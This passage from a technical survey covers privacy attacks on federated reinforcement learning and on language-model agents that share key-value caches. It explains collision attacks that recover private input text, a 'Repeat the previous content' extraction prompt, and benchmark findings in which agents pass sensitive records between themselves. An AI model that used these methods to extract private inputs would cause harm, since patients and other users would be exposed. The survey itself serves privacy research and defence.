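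This works less well if the outcome of an action is partly random. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip and it stays at 2, where the best q value is 9. A reward of 1.9 then gives a target of 10 as well, so either experience could have produced it. Because $f$ predicts a single next state, it favours the usual outcome even when the robot slipped.

He and Anle prove that the best-scoring candidates approximately match the gradient and approximately satisfy the penalties, but not that the true experience scores best. The state penalty can even worsen the true experience's score, because a robot that has just fallen over is far from its average state. They also state that the reward penalty keeps every optimal reward within its range, but a soft penalty doesn't guarantee that. If gradient matching contributes $(\tilde{r}-3)^2$ and the upper limit is 2, the total with equal weights is lowest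 at 2.5, which is above the limit.

### Errors in states, actions and rewards

He and Anle simulated three clients and a server. For tasks with image inputs (four Atari video games and a car-racing game), the clients used actor-critic, which learns while the agent acts. For simulated walking robots and a small grid game, they used BCQ, which learns from stored data. He and Anle compared their attack with four designed for supervised learning, including the gradient-matching method of *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The new attack recovered states and actions better on most tasks, while reward errors were similar for all five methods. Every method did very well on the grid game.

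The table shows what each penalty added when the other two were active. The dynamics model for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, was trained on 3,000 experiences.

| Penalty | Task | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Pong | PSNR of the state | 40.3 dB | 46.3 dB |
| State | Pong | actions correct | 85% | 93% |
| Reward range | Pong | mean absolute reward error | 0.33 | 0.08 |
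| Dynamics | Walker2d | MSE of the state | 0.000000029 | 0.000000021 |
| Dynamics | Walker2d | actions correct | 77% | 88% |

The reconstructed Walker2d states were almost exact even without the dynamics penalty, as one would expect if the gradient determines the state. The errors for Pong are harder to interpret because most of the screen never changes. For example, an otherwise perfect reconstruction of an 84-by-84-pixel frame could omit the ball, the most important object in the game, and still have a PSNR of 38.5 dB if the ball covered four pixels that each differed from the background by half the brightness range. He and Anle found that an older attack similarly left out the divers when reconstructing a frame of Seaquest, a submarine game. They do not report a blind-guess error, which for Pong would be the error from always guessing the average frame.

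The paper doesn't specify how close an estimate must be to count as correct for the walking robots, whose actions are continuous. Oddly, 12% of Walker2d's actions were wrong even though the states were nearly exact. If the network took states and actions together as inputs to a fully connected layer, simple division would have recovered both.

The attack's mean absolute error is not enough to determine whether it reveals the rewards in Pong, which are 1 or −1 when a player scores and 0 at every other step. If one step in 50 ended with a point, always guessing 0 would have a mean absolute error of 0.02, a quarter of the attack's. But if each of the attack's estimates was less than 0.5 from the true reward, rounding them to the nearest whole number would recover every reward exactly.

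He and Anle report a transition error, which is the difference between the reconstructed next state and the prediction of $f$, and which the attack itself minimizes. They report no separate error for the next state, one of the two quantities that the gradient leaves ambiguous. If the robot slipped and stayed at 2, a reconstructed next state of 3 would match the prediction of $f$ and have a transition error of 0, but it would still be wrong.

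They also ran the attack from ten random starting points per gradient to test whether its reconstructions were consistent. The penalties reduced the average distance between reconstructed states by 62% in Breakout, 55% in Seaquest and 19% for Ant, a four-legged robot. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since an attack that always returned the average state would be perfectly consistent.

### Sample data, batches and access

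The 3,000 experiences used to learn the dynamics were only 0.3% of the dataset, but the clients' private data came from the same dataset. An attacker with data from another robot or hospital might learn a less accurate model, and a poor model can increase the reconstruction error. When the dynamics were learned from 500 experiences, the error in Walker2d's states was nearly four times as high as with no dynamics penalty.

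Sometimes the environment's dynamics are the private data, as in the work of Pan and colleagues, who pointed out that several dynamics can explain the same policy. An attacker who wants the floor plan of a household robot's home can't assume a known dynamics model, because predicting where the robot will end up requires knowing where the walls are.

Recovery was much harder when experiences were batched together. In Pong, the MSE of the states rose from 0.000008 for a single experience to 0.00027 for a batch of three and 0.044 for a batch of ten. Reconstructions from batches larger than three were often mostly noise. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with far fewer inputs, the MSE was only 0.0003 for a batch of ten. Deep Q-learning commonly uses batches of 32 or more, which are much larger than those tested here.

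The attack also requires the gradient from a single client. If the server received only the sum of three clients' gradients, each computed from one experience, recovering the experiences would be the same problem as recovering a batch of three. Federated averaging hides more, because each update combines many training steps. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) gives the number of steps as $E\lceil N/B \rceil$, for $E$ passes over $N$ examples in batches of $B$. A client that made five passes over 1,000 experiences in batches of 100 would take 50 steps before sending its update.

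He and Anle tested Gaussian noise as a defence. These are the results for Hopper:

| Variance of the noise | Return earned by the policy | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 35.0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% |

Noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the policy. The paper calls this differential privacy but reports no $\varepsilon$, so the noise variances don't correspond to a known privacy guarantee. Laplace noise gave similar results, although the formula used to match its variance to that of the Gaussian noise actually makes the variance four times as large.

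The paper's main text calls homomorphic encryption insufficient, but its appendix calls it effective and reports a return of 93.7 for Hopper with a state MSE of 0.79. The appendix's conclusion is more plausible because an attacker without the key has no usable gradient to match. Rounding gradients to eight bits reduced the return to 70.3 and let the attacker reconstruct states with an MSE of 0.038.

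### Gradients in order

An attacker who sees gradients in order may not need a dynamics model, because the next state in one experience is the current state in the following one. On the track, the attacker would learn from the second gradient that the robot was at position 3. The attacker could then calculate the highest Q value at that position and solve for the reward.

Order also helps with REINFORCE, an algorithm whose gradient depends on the return $R_t$, the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onward. Li and colleagues recovered single returns with an average error below 0.000001. Two consecutive returns give the reward between them:

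$$r_t = R_t - \gamma R_{t+1}$$

With returns of 10 and 9 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 1.9.

Many algorithms break up the order in which experiences occurred. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that replay buffers, which store experiences for later training, exist partly to remove the correlation between consecutive steps. Shuffling the experiences stabilizes learning, but it also hides from the attacker which state followed which.

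*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied clients that send one gradient per step, in order. Simulated robots navigated indoor scenes using PPO or A2C, two actor-critic algorithms. The attacker trained a neural network on gradients, camera images and actions from 108 scenes, then used it to reconstruct images and actions from 12 others. The network also uses earlier gradients and its own earlier reconstructions.

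For PPO, the attack recovered every action in the main test and reconstructed images with an average PSNR of 18.8 dB. A learned attack that treated each gradient separately also recovered every action, but its images averaged only 16.8 dB. Longer sequences raised the PSNR from 12.9 dB with one step to 18.7 dB with eight and 20.3 dB with 64. With A2C, going beyond eight steps helped little.

Recovering the actions doesn't require a trained attacker. The error signals at the policy's output identify the chosen action, just as a classifier's identify the label of a single example. PPO and A2C also multiply the signals by the advantage, a measure of how much better the action turned out than expected. A negative advantage reverses the signs, but the chosen action's signal remains the largest in size. With only two actions, the signals are equal in size, so the attacker also needs the sign of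 the advantage. Bhujel and colleagues prove that this method still works when the algorithms add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, provided the bonus is small enough.

Averaging gradients over several steps removes much of this information. Bhujel and colleagues trained new attackers to infer the share of each action in a group of steps, and measured error as half the sum of the absolute errors in those shares. With groups of four, the error was 0.296, compared with 0.428 for guessing 20% for each of the five actions. With groups of eight, it was 0.268, compared with 0.304. A blind guess based on the typical shares in the attacker's own training data would be more accurate, so the gradients may have reduced the error by less than these differences.

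Removing 90% of each gradient's entries barely affected the attack on PPO. Clipping gradients and adding noise in the style of differential privacy reduced action recovery to about the 20% expected by chance. The reconstructed images were about equally poor at $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, even though the noise was much weaker at 10. The attacker had trained only on undefended gradients, so unfamiliar inputs may explain part of the failure, and training on defended gradients could produce a stronger attack. Bhujel and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected navigation, and they did not test secure aggregation, shuffled batches or algorithms that learn from replay buffers.

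## Recovering private inputs from the internal states that language-model agents share

Language-model agents can communicate by sending key-value caches instead of written messages. These caches store a model's internal representations of text it has read. An attacker who has a cache and the model's weights can often recover that text almost word for word. LCGuard is designed to prevent this by transforming each cache before an agent sends it. In one test, this cut a trained attacker's success rate from 87% to 22%, but the test didn't include the attacks that work best on ordinary caches.

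The private data here are the inputs an agent receives during use, such as a patient's record or a retrieved document, rather than training data.

### What a cache contains and why agents share it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. In every layer, it multiplies the vector $x_i$ for token $i$ by learned matrices to get a key and a value:

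$$k_i = x_i W_k, \qquad v_i = x_i W_v$$

To produce the next token, the model compares a new vector, the query, with the key of each earlier token. It then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best. These keys and values don't change, so the model stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them.

A second agent running on the same model can load the cache and continue as if it had read the text itself, so the agents don't have to write and process messages. In *LCGuard*'s efficiency test, agents that shared raw caches ran 4.1 times as fast as agents that exchanged text.

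Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested how much private information a receiver gets from a sender's cache. The sender read four invented facts, and the receiver answered a four-option question about them. With the sender's cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing.

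On standard maths and science questions, which the receiver could solve alone, the contents of the cache hardly affected accuracy. For the main family of models, replacing the right cache with one from a different question changed average accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Agents that share caches on such tasks may expose private inputs for very little gain in accuracy.

Cloud services sometimes reuse one customer's cache for another, which creates a different risk. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attackers who never see the cache but submit a guess at someone else's prompt and check whether a faster response reveals a match. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, point out that a common storage system reuses caches in blocks of 16 tokens, so these attackers must guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ possible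 blocks. An attacker who has the cache can test one position at a time and needs at most 1.6 million trials to recover the block.

### Reading a cache by trial and error

The collision attack in *Shadow in the Cache* recovers the input one token at a time. The attacker runs a copy of the model on each candidate for the first token, compares the resulting key with the stored one, and keeps the candidate whose key matches. They then repeat the search for the second token, keeping the recovered first token in front of it.

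Suppose the attacker has recovered "The patient has" and the next stored key is $(0.4, -1.2)$. If "asthma" produces the key $(0.9, 0.3)$ and "diabetes" produces $(0.4, -1.2)$, the next token is "diabetes". Real keys contain far more numbers, so accidental matches are unlikely.

The attack works best if the attacker first runs known texts through the model to learn how close a true match should be. With this calibration, the recovered text scored at least 0.98 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were this high for all five models and for the first, middle and last layers, each attacked separately, so one layer of the cache can be enough to recover the text.

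The attacker needs the target model's weights or a close approximation of them. Attacking a fine-tuned model with its base model's weights gave scores of 0.89, 0.26 and 0.76 for the three layers. Attacking LLaMA-2-7B with LLaMA-7B's weights gave scores below 0.1.

A cruder attack appends the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to the cache and lets the model continue. It scored only about 0.58 on average, but an agent that legitimately receives a cache could carry out this attack without extra tools.

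Converting a cache to another model's format doesn't remove the private text either. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) attacked caches that a learned mapper had converted this way. In one setting, they recovered 94.6% of the tokens and every private field in 500 synthetic records. In the first layer, a key depends only on the token and its position, so the attacker can prepare a table of keys in advance and match each key to the nearest entry.

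### Measuring leakage in text

RMSE doesn't suit text, because there is no natural numerical distance between "asthma" and "diabetes". *LCGuard* instead uses the probability that an attacker assigns to the true private input $s$, before and after seeing the shared caches $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(s)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(s \mid \mathcal{M})]$$

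Leakage is the gap $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$, with the prior loss in the role of the blind-guess error.

Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diagnoses. With logarithms to base 2, the prior loss is $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits. If the attacker reads the cache and gives the true diagnosis a probability of one half, the reconstruction loss is 1 bit. The cache has leaked 2 bits, or two-thirds of the prior loss.

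An attacker who misreads the cache and gives the true diagnosis a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits and a gap of −1 bit, which is analogous to negative variance explained. On average, the measured gap can't exceed the information in the cache, but it can be much smaller if the attacker is weak.

### Training the sender against a decoder

The attacker in LCGuard is a decoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct private inputs from shared caches. Training alternates between two steps:

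1. Keep the sender's transformation fixed and adjust the decoder to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the transformation to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$.

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures how poorly the agents perform the task, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to privacy. The second step therefore favours caches that are useful to the other agents but make it hard for the decoder to reconstruct the private inputs.

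The paper's main formula has a different sign. With $\phi$ for the transformation's parameters and $\psi$ for the decoder's, and leaving out the sum over agents, it is

$$\min_\phi \max_\psi \left[\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\right]$$

Taken literally, this would train the sender to make reconstruction easier and the decoder to make it worse. The formula that matches the two steps is

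$$\min_\phi \max_\psi \left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\right]$$

For example, let $\beta$ be 0.5. One transformation has a task loss of 1.0 and a reconstruction loss of 0.5, while another has losses of 1.2 and 2.5. The printed formula gives totals of 1.25 and 2.45, so minimising it selects the first transformation, which leaks more. The corrected formula gives 0.75 and −0.05, so minimising it selects the second. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the paper's pseudocode has the minus sign and attack success fell as $\beta$ rose.

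### Two scores that count different things

The table shows *LCGuard*'s results for four agents in a chain, all running Qwen3-4B. The tasks come from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether agents disclose information inappropriately. The per-agent version of LCGuard trains against a decoder that sees one message at a time, and the full-system version trains against a decoder that sees all the messages.

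| Protection | Leak rate | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw caches) | 0.580 | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| PrivAct | 0.180 | 0.845 | 0.612 |
| ADAPT (adds noise to caches) | 0.150 | 0.332 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, per agent | 0.226 | 0.259 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, full system | 0.199 | 0.216 | 0.710 |

PrivAct has one of the lowest leak rates, yet its attack success is almost as high as with no protection. This happens because the two scores measure different things. In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained agents to keep sensitive information out of their responses, and scored privacy by having a judge model check the team's final text for sensitive items. LCGuard calculates its leak rate as 1 minus a privacy score from the same protocol. For attack success, a judge model compares the decoder's reconstruction with the true private input and decides whether they mean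 the same thing.

PrivAct's agents mostly kept secrets out of their final text, but they sent unaltered caches from which the decoder recovered 84.5% of the private inputs. The leak rate, which fell from 0.580 to 0.199 under full-system LCGuard, also measures what appears in final responses. The paper uses "leakage" for the gap between prior and reconstruction loss too, but that is a separate measure. The fall in attack success from 0.871 to 0.216 is the evidence that private inputs became harder to recover from the caches.

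The paper also reports the gap as a share of the prior loss. By its definition, 0 means strong privacy, but the paper treats higher values as better in its results, where it reports 0.31 for raw caches and 0.82 for full-system LCGuard. If these values are actually 1 minus the share, the raw caches removed 69% of the decoder's uncertainty and the protected caches removed 18%.

*LCGuard* reports no such baseline for attack success, which would be how often the judge accepts a guess made without any cache. If a fifth of the private inputs were the same diagnosis, an attacker could succeed 20% of the time by always guessing it, and a success rate of 0.216 would mean almost no leak.

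Some of the paper's other results look unreliable. For both Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-8B, every method has the same helpfulness and attack success figures, to three decimals, on PrivacyLens as on AgentLeak, a different benchmark. Separate experiments would hardly ever produce such a match, especially in the chain setting, where the number of agents also differs.

The results in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) show that agents' final output is a poor guide to how much private data they expose internally, even when they communicate in words. The paper presents 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, and identifies seven channels through which data can escape, including tool calls, logs and saved files. Its main tests covered three channels and used older models such as GPT-4o. Sensitive data appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and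 68.8% of messages between agents. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

The 68.8% figure includes unnecessary internal sharing even if no outsider sees it, so it measures exposure rather than successful attacks. A person can find a medical record in those messages by reading them, but a cache is a large array of numbers and is much harder to check.

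### One message or all of them

An attacker may see a single message or everything the agents send. Messages that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret together, as the random pieces in secret sharing do. Measuring the leakage from each message separately and adding up the results would therefore miss some leaks.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied this problem with agents that answer questions in text. In their main example, one agent has the name for each customer number, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can then infer that he is checking himself for heart disease.

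The tests covered 119 scenarios and gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results are close to a worst case. Two of the three models blocked only 31% to 39% of sensitive queries when they just reasoned step by step. When agents also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn, they blocked 89% to 97%, but success on legitimate requests fell to between 53% and 62%. When agents pooled their query histories and each had a veto, they blocked 86% to 90%, with 66% to 70% success on legitimate requests. An agent that sees only its own queries is less likely to notice that someone is combining answers to infer a secret.

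LCGuard's full-system version applies the same idea to caches, and its attack success was 0.216, compared with 0.259 for the per-agent version. But the two versions also used different default privacy weights, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 for the full system and 0.25 for the per-agent version. In a separate test of the full system, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut attack success by 0.05, slightly more than the difference between the two versions. The higher $\beta$ could therefore explain the whole reduction in attack success. It wouldn't explain why the full system was also more helpful, since raising $\beta$ reduced helpfulness in that test.

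### Would the protection stop a new attacker?

A transformation can defeat one decoder without removing any information. If the sender reversed the sign of every number in the cache, a decoder trained on ordinary caches would fail, but a new one could quickly learn to recover the input from the reversed numbers. The fair test is to freeze the transformation and train new decoders on its output until they stop improving.

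*LCGuard* tests decoders of three sizes. Attack success was 0.285 for a small network, 0.320 for a two-layer transformer and 0.365 for a four-layer one. Success was still rising at the largest size, so the test doesn't establish an upper limit. The decoders may also not have been new attackers against a fixed defense, because LCGuard may have trained a new transformation against each one. That would explain why helpfulness fell slightly with the strongest decoder, from 0.730 to 0.725. An attacker who only reads the caches could not cause that drop.

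These figures also fit poorly with the main results. The paper attributes them to Qwen3-4B. The accompanying test of $\beta$ is supposed to use the same model and task, but its scores at $\beta = 0$ are identical to those for raw caches with Qwen3-8B.

The collision attack would be a harder test, because it needs no decoder. LCGuard changes each key by adding a correction:

$$K' = K + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\text{LN}(K)\big)$$

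Here $\text{LN}$ rescales the key, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices. An attacker who has these matrices can run each candidate token through the model, apply the same correction and look for a match, without having to reverse the correction.

The correction would prevent this only if it made different tokens look alike, and its design makes that difficult. By default, $W_2$ has a quarter as many columns as the key has numbers, so the correction can change the key in at most a quarter of its dimensions. For example, if a key is $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and the only column of $W_2$ is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, the correction can change only the 4. In general, each unchanged dimension is a combination of several of the key's numbers, but an attacker who knows $W_2$ can calculate it exactly. The unchanged three-quarters of a real key would probably be enough to identify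 most tokens.

*LCGuard* assumes that the attacker knows only the model family. Such limited knowledge might keep outsiders from recovering private inputs this way, but a compromised agent in the same team could have both the model and the matrices.

An attacker may have an even easier route. LCGuard transforms only the final layer's keys and values, while LatentMAS, the cache-sharing method used in the Qwen3-4B tests, shares those of every layer. If the earlier layers' keys and values are shared unaltered, the attacker can run the collision attack on the first layer instead.

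## What reconstruction error leaves out

The usual measure of reconstruction error, RMSE, is an average over records, so a system can expose a few people completely and still have an error almost as high as if it had revealed nothing. RMSE also scores only a single numerical guess from one attack. Still, research on location privacy provides a good argument for measuring error.

### The case for measuring error

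Many apps blur or hide a user's position before sending it. To compare such protections, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2011) distinguished three properties of an attack in *Quantifying Location Privacy*. Accuracy is how well the attacker calculates the probabilities that the evidence supports. Certainty is how strongly those probabilities favour one answer. Correctness is how close the attacker's answer is to the truth, and Shokri and colleagues argued that only correctness determines the user's privacy.

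Suppose an attacker gives a 90% chance that a commuter is at her office and a 10% chance that she is at a hospital 6 km away. Today she is at the hospital. The attacker is fairly certain, and may have used the evidence perfectly, but is mostly wrong. Shokri and colleagues measure this with the expected error,

$$\sum_x \hat{p}(x \mid o)\,\lVert x - x_c \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}(x \mid o)$ is the probability that the attacker gives to location $x$ after observing $o$, and $x_c$ is the true location. Here it is $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ km. On a normal day at the office, it would be $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$ km, although the attacker would be exactly as certain.

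Shokri and colleagues tested the idea on eight hours of movements by 20 vehicles around San Francisco, dividing the area into 40 regions. They counted every wrong region as an error of 1 and compared the attacker's error with entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker's probabilities are spread. For some vehicles, the attacker was completely wrong, but entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, was as low as 0.2, which put these users' privacy at as little as a fifth of its actual level.

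Another common measure, k-anonymity, counts how many users share the same blurred location. It did worse, sometimes overestimating privacy and sometimes underestimating it. If 20 patients are all in one clinic, for example, each has 19 others to hide among, but the attacker still knows where they all are.

However, when an attacker is confidently wrong about where a user is, the user's privacy may come from flaws in the attack. If the attacker's probabilities were accurate, users would rarely be in a region that the attacker had almost ruled out. The attacker in this test first had to match anonymous traces to users, and a wrong match could cause this kind of confident error, which a better attacker might avoid.

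### Measuring uncertainty instead

A decade earlier, *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms* (Agrawal and Aggarwal, 2001) had criticized a measure that scored privacy by the width of the interval in which an attacker could place a private value, and proposed one based on entropy instead.

In their example, a private value is equally likely to lie between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5. Its owner adds random noise between −1 and 1 before sharing it. The noise covers an interval of width 2, so the older measure gives a privacy of 2. But an attacker who knows the data's distribution can narrow the range further. A shared value of 1.7, for example, can only have come from a private value between 0.7 and 1.

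Agrawal and Aggarwal's measure starts from the differential entropy of the private value $X$, which has probability density $f$:

$$h(X) = -\int f(x) \log_2 f(x)\,dx, \qquad \text{privacy} = 2^{h(X)}$$

The result is the width of an evenly spread distribution with the same uncertainty. In the example, it is 2 before the attacker sees the noisy value. Afterwards it is about 0.78, so the owner has lost about 61% of their privacy. (The paper gives 0.84 and 58%, apparently because it mixes natural and base-2 logarithms.)

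Under reconstruction error, the best estimate from the noisy value explains about 98% of the variance, with an RMSE of 0.25 compared with about 2.02 for a blind guess. This result differs from the entropy-based one because most of the blind-guess error comes from not knowing which interval the value is in. Learning the interval halves the entropy-based measure, from 2 to 1, but reduces the RMSE from 2.02 to 0.29.

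*Differential entropy and privacy* (Cook, 2023) explains that a variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an entropy-based privacy of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}$, or about $4.13\sigma$. A small reconstruction error therefore means that the attacker has little uncertainty left about the value. A large error does not guarantee high uncertainty, because the attacker's best estimate can be far from a value that is almost fully known.

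### A few records recovered exactly

Suppose an attack recovers 1% of records exactly and learns nothing about the rest, for which it guesses the mean. If all the records vary equally, then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times \sigma^2} \approx 0.995\,\sigma$$

If we take the drone experiment's 0.23 as the error of a blind guess, this attack would score 0.2288, which still rounds to 0.23. The attacker could recover about 4% of the records, or about 400 patients in a database of 10,000, before the rounded score dropped to 0.22.

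A designer who aims only for a high average error can end up with a system like the location app described in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2017). The app flips a weighted coin before each report. On heads, it sends the user's exact location, and on tails, it sends the same central point wherever the user is.

If users are on average 8 km from that point and the coin is fair, the reports are on average 4 km off. The attacker's average error is also 4 km, because the best guess is the reported location. Oya and colleagues prove that no other method whose reports are off by 4 km on average can give the attacker a higher average error. By that standard the coin is an optimal protection, yet half of the reports reveal the user's exact location and the other half are too far off to be much use to the user.

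The same problem affects tests of membership inference. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, ran a standard attack on models trained on half of CIFAR-10. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of training examples overall but the most vulnerable example 99.9% of the time, so the average greatly understates the risk to the person whose example that is.

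### Known except for the sign

Let $X$ be a private number with a standard normal distribution, and suppose that its absolute value $|X|$ is public. If $|X|$ is 2, then $X$ is either 2 or −2, with equal probability. The expected squared error of a guess $g$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2-g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2-g)^2 = 4 + g^2$$

which is lowest at $g = 0$. The same is true for every other value of $|X|$, so the best guess is always 0, just as it is for someone who has seen nothing. The RMSE equals the blind-guess error of 1 and the variance explained is 0, even though the attacker has narrowed $X$ down to two possible values.

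Suppose a stalker knows that someone lives exactly 2 km from a station along a straight road, but not in which direction. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the station itself, where the person doesn't live, but the stalker could still find them by checking the two possible addresses.

Scoring the better of two guesses reveals the leak, as long as the baseline is scored the same way. An attacker who sees $|X|$ guesses $|X|$ and $-|X|$, and the better guess has an error of 0. Without $|X|$, the best pair of guesses is about 0.8 and −0.8, with an RMSE of about 0.60.

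Agrawal and Aggarwal's measure also detects this leak, because two points have zero width and so leave zero privacy. But this may overstate the leak. If $X$ is a company's profit and the company only wants to hide whether it made a loss, $|X|$ reveals nothing about the secret. Reward functions raise a similar difficulty, since an estimate can be far from the true rewards and still predict an agent's behaviour perfectly.

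### One sensitive field among many

Suppose a medical record has 50 fields, scaled to have equal variance, and one of them is whether the patient has HIV. An attacker who recovers that field exactly and learns nothing about the others has an RMSE that is $\sqrt{49/50}$, or 99%, of the blind-guess error. An attacker who recovers the other 49 fields and learns nothing about HIV has an RMSE that is $\sqrt{1/50}$, or 14%, of the blind-guess error. By reconstruction error, the second attack leaks far more, but many patients would worry more about the first.

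Smart electricity meters present a similar problem. They report a household's power use every few minutes, and someone who sees the readings may want to work out how much power the household is using or simply whether anyone is home. Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Cost Management in Smart Meters Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested these as separate attacks on a household that hides its usage with a battery. If the appliances need 2 kW and the battery supplies 1.3 kW, the meter reads only 0.7 kW.

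The researchers used a year or more of combined daily records from real homes and trained one neural network to infer the true load and another to infer occupancy. They scored the second by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy when someone is home and when the house is empty. Random guessing scores 50%. The attacker scored more than 85% when the battery's controller considered only cost, and less than 65%, still better than chance, when it considered only privacy.

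The error in the inferred load can't replace a separate test of whether an attacker can infer occupancy. Suppose a house is occupied half the time. It uses 0.2 kW when empty and an average of 1.2 kW when occupied, with a standard deviation of 1 kW. An attacker who learns only whether anyone is home would guess 0.2 or 1.2 kW. Those guesses explain only a third of the variance in the load (0.25 of 0.75 kW²), even though the attacker knows exactly when the house is empty. Conversely, if a large water heater runs on a timer, an attacker may predict most of the load without learning whether anyone is home.

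In *Privacy Partitioning*, Chi, Owusu and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for photographs. In their scenario, part of a neural network runs on the user's device and the rest runs on a server. An attacker on the server may try to rebuild the photograph from the intermediate output, or only to infer the user's gender or emotions.

### A weak attacker

Suppose a device encodes the private values 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 4, 1 and 3, and each value is equally common. The correlation between the private values and the codes is zero, so an attacker who fits a straight line to the data will always guess 2.5. The RMSE is then 1.12, the same as if the attacker had guessed 2.5 without seeing the codes, even though a table with four entries would recover every value exactly.

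A low reconstruction error is evidence of a leak if the baseline is fair, but a high error may mean only that the attack was poor. The next section covers mathematical bounds, which are meant to address this problem by limiting what any attacker could reconstruct.

Aerni and colleagues retested five defences against membership inference that had done well in earlier tests. They adapted the attack to each defence and measured leakage on the most vulnerable examples. They found about ten times as much leakage as the earlier tests had, and the defences ranked in a completely different order.

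They also compared the five defences with differentially private training, adding so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. It still protected the data better than any of the five, with similar model accuracy. The earlier tests had used versions of differentially private training with much lower accuracy, which made the five defences look better.

Some privacy scores don't involve an attacker at all. In the first smart-meter study, the controller judged privacy by how close the meter's readings stayed to a constant 0.7 kW. A follow-up, *Privacy-Cost Management in Smart Meters with Mutual Information-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), shows how this can fail. If the true load is $y$ and the meter reports

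$$z = 0.2y + 0.7$$

then loads of 0.5 and 3 kW become readings of 0.8 and 1.3 kW. These are much flatter, but an attacker can subtract 0.7 and multiply by 5 to get the exact loads. Replacing 0.2 with 0.02 would improve the flatness score tenfold, and the attacker would only have to multiply by 50 instead. Reconstruction error handles this case correctly, because an attacker who fits a straight line has an error of 0.

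### Comparing images as people see them

Pixel errors can be a poor guide to what a person would recognize in a reconstructed photograph. If an attacker recovers a face perfectly except that every pixel is 0.2 too bright on a scale from 0 to 1, the RMSE is 0.2. A blurred, unrecognizable picture could have a lower error. Researchers therefore also use measures designed to reflect perception.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images $x$ and $y$ in small windows. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is

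$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. In a window with a mean brightness of 0.4, the overly bright face would score 0.92. But SSIM can also fail badly. A photographic negative scores about −1 where the mean brightness is 0.5, although anyone can turn it back into the original.

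Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network trained on photographs, then adds up the weighted squared differences between the network's internal features over several layers. Lower scores mean more similar images. Scores from different networks aren't directly comparable. *MAUI* (2025), which describes an attack on federated learning, uses AlexNet, while *Unsafe2Safe* (2026), a method for anonymizing photographs, uses VGG-16.

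The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. It calculates the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of each set's features and combines them:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. An attacker who generated realistic faces of people who don't exist could get a good FID without recovering anyone's photograph.

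### Asking people what they recognize

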